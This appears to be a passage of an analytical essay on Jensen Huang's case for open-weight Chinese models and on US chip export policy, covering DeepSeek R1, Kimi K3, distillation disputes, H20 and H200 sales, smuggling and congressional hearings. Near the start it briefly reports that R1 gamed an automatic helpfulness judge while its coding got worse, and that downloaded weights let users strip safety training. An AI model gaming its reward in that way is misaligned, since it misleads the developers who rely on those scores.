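Huang argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them and find their faults. His example, DeepSeek's published research, is a fair one. The R1 paper describes a failure in which the model learned to score well with an automatic judge of helpfulness while its programming got worse. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025 also gave R1's training cost and hardware, which the January version had left out. But these benefits came from publishing research. The public had been able to download R1's parameters for eight months by then, and could not tell from them which chips had trained it.

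The usual objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, fix a weakness for all its users at once, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. The comparison with open-source software only partly holds, because most people who run a web server want security patches, while someone using a model to plan an attack would rather keep the old version.

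Users can also remove the safeguards. DeepSeek labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a second automatic judge on them, and used that judge to train R1 to behave safely. That training changed R1's parameters, which anyone can download and change again. Huang advertised this freedom at his press conference, saying of DeepSeek and Kimi that "you can fine-tune them for anything you want".

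Openness allows both scrutiny and misuse, and which matters more depends on what a model can do. For R1 in early 2025, Huang probably had the better case. The gains to researchers and small companies were large, and the possible harm was limited by how much the model knew and how reliably it could act. The balance gets worse as models become more capable, because a single misuse can do more damage and the release still cannot be undone. Huang's phrase "the safest path" does not account for this change in risk.

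### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

A year later Huang made the same case to Washington about much stronger models. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at far lower prices. Moonshot promised to let developers download the weights soon afterwards. The shares of Nvidia and other chipmakers fell, and some officials and American AI companies pressed for restrictions on Chinese models.

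Huang replied on 21 July in an interview with Axios, published as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. He said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models, and that there was "zero possibility" of China driving US companies out of business. He argued that investors had misread DeepSeek in 2025 and were now misreading Kimi, because cheap AI means more users and so more demand for chips.

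Nvidia's interest is plain, since it can sell hardware to whoever runs a model, whichever country the model comes from. But those sales are not guaranteed, because competitors can also adapt open Chinese models to their own chips. The CloudMatrix384 paper describes doing this with DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips.

Three days later Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about twenty others had signed it. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not.

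Much of the dispute was about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had seen "watermarks" of US models inside Chinese ones, and that sanctions were possible. Huang told Axios that learning from other sources, including other AIs, was "fundamental to intelligence". He accepted that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

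The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to make its small models from R1. The complaint against Moonshot is that it copied without permission, and showing that the technique is useful doesn't rebut that. Watermarks would be evidence of copying, though they wouldn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it. If much of it did, that would weaken what Huang had told Dong about Chinese innovation, because Moonshot would have got around its chip shortage partly by using the results of American computing.

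Huang rejected the idea that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door. Companies can run such a model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that controls what the model can reach. This is a good answer for a company worried about its own data, but it doesn't protect people from an attacker who downloads the model to use against them.

He then applied the argument to Claude Mythos, an American model that is unusually good at cybersecurity work. Anthropic had restricted access to it, and Huang said the company should offer it to everyone as a service. He thought holding it back achieved little because "open models are available anyhow". That is true only if the open models are about as capable as Mythos. Otherwise, the restriction still gives defenders time to prepare. And if the open models are as capable, one company's decision to publish its weights has cancelled the caution of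 all the others, as opponents of open weights feared.

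## The export-control debate after the interview, July 2025 to December 2026

Huang claimed that China's AI would advance with or without Nvidia. If Nvidia made no difference to China, a ban would achieve little, but sales would also bring the United States little beyond Nvidia's revenue. His claim therefore supports exports only if sales slow Huawei's growth or keep Chinese developers on American technology.

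Whether Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make only 200,000. Huawei will sell all of them whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power. If Huawei could make the full million, each Nvidia chip would instead replace a Huawei one. The case for selling is therefore much stronger if Huawei is short of customers. Over several years the two limits are harder to separate, because a company with guaranteed customers can invest more in capacity.

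### The fourth-best chip

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July 2025 that he wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He said the United States would keep back its three best chips and sell China the "fourth best", staying a step ahead of what China could build. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Bloomberg that selling a weaker Nvidia chip would deny Huawei market share that it could use to grow and compete abroad.

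John Moolenaar put the opposing case to Lutnick on 18 July, in a letter from his committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could make in quantity, not with better American chips. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million. Moolenaar concluded that a ban was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese chips, because there would not be enough of them.

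His argument about quantity is strong, but he overstated the H20's quality. He wrote that it "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. The CloudMatrix384 paper on Huawei's systems lists the company's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about five times the H20's speed. The H20 reads memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.2. On paper, the H20 was therefore better for some inference but much worse for training. These specifications don't measure reliability, however, and Moolenaar later cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical problems.

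On 25 August he proposed a compromise, a "rolling technical threshold", in his second letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). It would let American companies sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China produced at commercial scale. Intelligence agencies would assess that chip each year, and BIS would set limits on processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. The proposal would also cap China's total computing power, including its own chips, at 10% of America's.

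The plan resembles Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead, but Moolenaar objected to the "fourth best" formula because it depends on American progress. Each time Nvidia releases a better chip, the fourth best improves too, even if Huawei has made no progress.

The 10% cap is looser than it sounds. If all chips counted equally, 10% of the 14 million American chips for 2025 would be 1.4 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 would leave 1.2 million for imports, almost as many as the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by early 2025, by IFP's calculation. Chips that China already owned would reduce this allowance, but H20s would use little of it if BIS counted processing power instead of chips. The limit on each chip's quality would probably have mattered more than the cap.

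### Beijing's answer

Lutnick and Moolenaar both assumed that China would buy whatever Washington allowed. Dong's question to Huang about whether the H20 would put pressure on domestic innovation echoed a common suspicion in China that Washington had released the chip to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick had more or less confirmed it on television. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that their reaction had contributed to the campaign against the H20.

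On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of one, though it could cite American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. On 10 August, three weeks after CCTV aired its flattering half-hour interview with Huang, the CCTV-affiliated social media account Yuyuan Tantian said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it.

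Chinese officials also asked the large internet firms to justify their H20 orders and discouraged new ones. In September, the regulator told the firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in exchange for export licences. He said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and it did not fit either side's reasoning about security. A payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger posed by the H20 in Chinese hands.

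The 15% share would have raised little money because Nvidia sold so few H20 chips. The company reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to 26 October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. A 15% share of the October-quarter sales would have been $7.5 million.

In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and he blamed American policy. The 95% cannot describe the whole market just before the fall, because the IDC figures on *Face to Face* gave Chinese chips 34.6% of it in 2024, leaving at most about 65% for Nvidia. American policy was also only partly to blame. Washington had stopped H20 sales in April, but by October it was licensing them and Beijing was discouraging customers from buying. Huang could reply that years of American bans had led Beijing to avoid relying on American suppliers, though China's drive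 for its own chips began before the bans.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, following a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US government began to consider applications case by case. The H200 has the H100's full processor. It is about a third faster than the Ascend 910C at arithmetic and has 50% more memory bandwidth, which is more than the marginal improvement that Moolenaar had proposed.

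The US government approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips were made in Taiwan and had to pass through the United States first, where the government charged a 25% import tariff to collect its share without taxing exports.

H200 sales began slowly, bringing in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s over six months. Sales of licensed chips from the same generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 sells for more than an H20,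 which cost about $12,000, that is fewer than 200,000 chips. AsiaOne says several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia can't have counted most of them in its $2.4 billion, because that figure divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 a chip.

The stockpile is the best test so far of the argument for selling. Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. The stockpile in Hong Kong held roughly as many chips, each more powerful than a 910C. Chinese companies needed these chips, but their government withheld them to reduce its dependence on American technology. Lutnick was probably right that Chinese developers would take American chips if they could, but he had not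 allowed for a government willing to give up computing power to stop them. Sacks had recognized the problem by December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

The evidence also counts against an overly optimistic reading of Huang's premise. In January 2026, a think tank witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China's inability to make advanced chips at scale was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. In the testimony, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), the witness contrasted this with Huang's remark to the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race". Huang had soon softened that remark, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

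On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Jones could have been referring to the US government or the Chinese government.

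### Smuggled and rented chips

Besides licensed sales, China also obtained American AI chips through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the smuggled chips directly, but the middle estimate is not far below the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output for 2025. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales.

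Such figures make it harder to judge what China can do without Nvidia, because China has had access to Nvidia hardware. The same doubt applies to Kimi K3, the model Huang defended in July 2026. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing the model.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Engineers in Beijing, for example, could use chips in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. Moolenaar had called this a loophole in August 2025 and proposed that rented chips face the same technical threshold as exported ones and that cloud companies keep records of each job.

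A rule of 19 November 2026 was stricter. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers certain other countries under US arms embargoes.

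"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. H800s have the same processing power per chip, so the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained V3 would be almost three times the limit, while the 512 it used to turn V3 into R1 would fall below it. The rule would require a licence to rent a cluster for training a large model from scratch, but a company could still do some important later training without one.

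Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators cannot easily avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned users.

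Moonshot's expectations give a rough measure of how much foreign chips matter to its progress. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot would still advance without Nvidia's chips, as Huang said, but at half the pace or less. That is a large difference in a field where models fall behind within a few months. However, the forecast covers only one company, which might find other chips or more efficient methods.

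### Huang before Congress

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned soon afterwards. By 1 December he was answering questions from two House committees investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was an Nvidia customer.

His prepared statement that day repeated the argument that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes quotes his comparison with mobile networks: "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G". But Beijing had been protecting that market itself. Hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, so Washington could not open the market simply by approving more sales.

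Huang also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre the week before.

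At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December he conceded more, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centres. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said their users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem".

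That is a plausible account of how chips go missing, but Huang had previously expressed more certainty. According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026), he used to be sure that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. In nearly 12 hours of testimony before the House committees, he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

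Huang proposed Fleet Intelligence as a remedy, Nvidia software that helps verify where a chip is. Nvidia says the expanded programme will cover more than 100,000 data centre chips, about half as many as xAI had in a single data centre in mid-2025. Huang admitted that some customers and countries might refuse it. China is an obvious candidate, since its regulator had summoned Nvidia over location tracking the year before.

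Republicans and Democrats attacked him. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his view that older American chips should compete abroad with government permission "totally unacceptable". Elizabeth Warren, who had written to him before his 2025 trip, said the main questions were how he had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

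Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that a Republican senator had also demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had already responded to much of Huang's argument. In January 2026 he called shipping the H200 "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He also rejected the argument for binding China into American supply chains. Analytics India Magazine reports his view that spreading American technology may make sense for telecoms but that AI is too powerful to treat the same way, an objection that applies equally to Huang's later comparison with 5G.

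Amodei gave his reasons in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. China can make only a limited number of chips, and under AI's "scaling laws" a model's performance improves predictably with the computing power used to train it. He concluded that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He thought distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

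Amodei's conclusion is compatible with what Huang told CCTV, because China can keep advancing without Nvidia and still remain behind. Huang's case for selling also requires that American chips keep China dependent without helping it catch up. But one company expects to work half as fast without them, which is evidence that they do help.
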